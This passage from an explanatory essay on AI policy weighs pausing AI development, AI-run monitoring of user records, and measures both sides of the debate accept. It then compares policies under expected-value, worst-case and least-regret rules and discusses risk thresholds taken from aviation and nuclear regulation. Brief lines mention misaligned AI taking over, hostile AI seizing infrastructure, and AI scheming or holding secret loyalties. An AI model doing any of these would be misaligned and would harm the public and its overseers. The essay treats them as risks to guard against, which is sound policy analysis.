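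A pause in AI development involves the same conflict. It would give safety research time to catch up, which Barak considers the best reason to pause. But inspectors would need intrusive powers to verify it, and it could entrench today's leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers.

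Better design can reduce the conflict. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and spend a decade solving alignment and spreading AI's power widely. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the plan includes complete openness about research.

Monitoring can also replace some restrictions. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for an attack. The officer may as well try if the model can only refuse, but may not dare if the attempt could expose the whole operation. Monitoring requires companies to keep some record of users' activity, however, which conflicts with privacy. Barak would let only AI monitors read these records, with strict rules about what they can report. That would help, although whoever writes the rules could use the same monitors to find political opponents.

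Some measures involve much less conflict. The AI Futures Project's scenarios and "AI as Normal Technology" set out very different expectations, but the two sides have written a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides accept transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The measures below draw on their proposals and Barak's.

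| Measure | Effect at levels 1 and 2 | Effect at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI trustworthy and controllable | Fewer accidents | Lower chance that misaligned AI takes over |
| Better security for hospitals, power grids and small public bodies | Less crime and fewer blackouts | Fewer systems that a hostile AI could seize |
| Screening of DNA orders and early detection of outbreaks | Smaller or fewer pandemics | One route to extinction becomes harder |
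| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Companies learn from one another's failures | Earlier warning of scheming or secret loyalties |
| Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the press | Less corruption and abuse | Harder for anyone to take power permanently |

These measures are weakest against level 5, where most of the effect would come indirectly from preventing a takeover.

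### Three policies in three worlds

Governments must make some choices before they know how AI will develop. Suppose a government must choose between open access, restricted access and resilience. Under resilience, it spends heavily on defences and limits access only briefly. It does not know whether progress will be slow, whether AGI will arrive and spread widely, or whether a few people will hold it. The table shows a score for each policy in each of these cases, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The numbers are illustrative.

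| Policy | Slow progress | AGI widely deployed | AGI held by a few | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 95 | 10 | 60 | **67.5** | 10 | 45 |
| Restricted access | 45 | 55 | 35 | 44 | **35** | 50 |
| Resilience | 85 | 30 | 50 | 63.5 | 30 | **25** |

Open access works well if progress is slow, but very badly if anyone can use AGI to make a weapon. Restricting access helps most in the second case, but it gives up many of AI's benefits if progress is slow, and if a small group already has AGI, it makes that group more powerful.

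The **expected value** rule weights each score by its probability and selects the policy with the highest total. If the three worlds have chances of 50, 20 and 30 per cent, that policy is open access, which scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 67.5. The **worst-case** rule selects the policy with the highest minimum score, which is restricted access at 35. The **least-regret** rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best score in each world and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. That policy is resilience, which never falls more than 25 points short.

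All three rules have faults. Expected value depends on the probabilities. With these scores, resilience ranks above open access whenever the chance of widely deployed AGI is more than one-third. If that chance is 80 per cent, with 10 per cent for each of the others, restricted access ranks first. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI policy because there are no comparable past events and no precise models for calculating the probabilities. Their criticism of the numbers is fair, but a government that chooses resilience over open access still assumes that widely deployed AGI is reasonably likely, even if it never states a probability.

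The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it compares only each policy's worst score. It would still select restricted access if slow progress were almost certain and that policy's score under slow progress fell from 45 to 36.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option the least-regret rule selects. Suppose the government also considers a total ban on advanced AI, which scores 85 in the world where AGI would otherwise spread widely and 20 in the other two. Resilience is now 55 points short of the best score in that world, while the largest regret for restricted access is still 50. The rule therefore switches from resilience to restricted access, even though the ban has a largest regret of 75 and comes joint last.

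Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong. This is closest to the least-regret rule, and it seems the most sensible starting point when people disagree this much. It works better if the government can revise its choice. A government can lift restrictions later, provided nobody has used them to entrench their power, but it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. That is a reason for some caution about open access even where the expected value favours it.

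### How industries set limits on risk

Engineers and regulators rarely use any of these three rules on its own. The international standard ISO 31000, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes it, advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss and divide their effort accordingly. Many industries also set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples:

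- In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours.
- In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Between the two British limits, operators have to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

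The British limits can be applied to AI because extinction would kill every member of the public, so the chance of extinction is also a risk of death for each person. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave extinction by AI a 3 per cent chance by 2100, or about one in 2,600 a year, which is nearly four times the unacceptable level. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the unacceptable level but about 50 times the broadly acceptable one. Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, so this comparison is lenient. However, the forecasters had nothing like the decades of data on pumps and valves that a nuclear plant's operator can use to support its estimate.

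The operator's method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what else would have to fail, and multiply the chances. If a pump fails once in ten years, its backup fails one time in 100, and the staff fail to respond one time in ten, the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 a year.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI is harder to assess because engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI might fail in a way that nobody listed. The paper's version of probabilistic risk assessment starts with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down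 their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of three steps has a chance of between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. A limit of one in 10,000 falls inside that range, so the assessment cannot show whether the system meets it. It can still show which step contributes most to the uncertainty and so should be studied next.

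Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mostly indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how far its model may raise the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. It then works out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. In daily decisions, it tests for those abilities instead of estimating the risk each time. Each capability threshold then has a reason behind it that outsiders can examine. But a company under pressure to release a model could still choose assumptions that make the risk look low, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

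Some standards don't require an estimate of probability. A regulator can require the best available technology, or the consent of the people exposed to the risk. A technology standard is practical for AI, since a regulator could require every developer to match the best monitoring in the industry. However, the best available technology may not be good enough. Consent works for a clinical trial, but everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction, and no company could get everyone's consent.

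When nobody can estimate a risk in advance, regulators can also rely on measures that work after harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Marchant and Stevens on two such measures, liability and resilience, and they think these suit AI better than calculating its risks before deployment. This is reasonable at levels 1 and 2, because there will be people left to sue, rebuild and write better rules. At levels 3 to 5, nobody could correct the mistake, so liability cannot help, and developers would have to show that a system was safe enough before they built or deployed it. Resilience can still help by stopping a smaller shock from growing.
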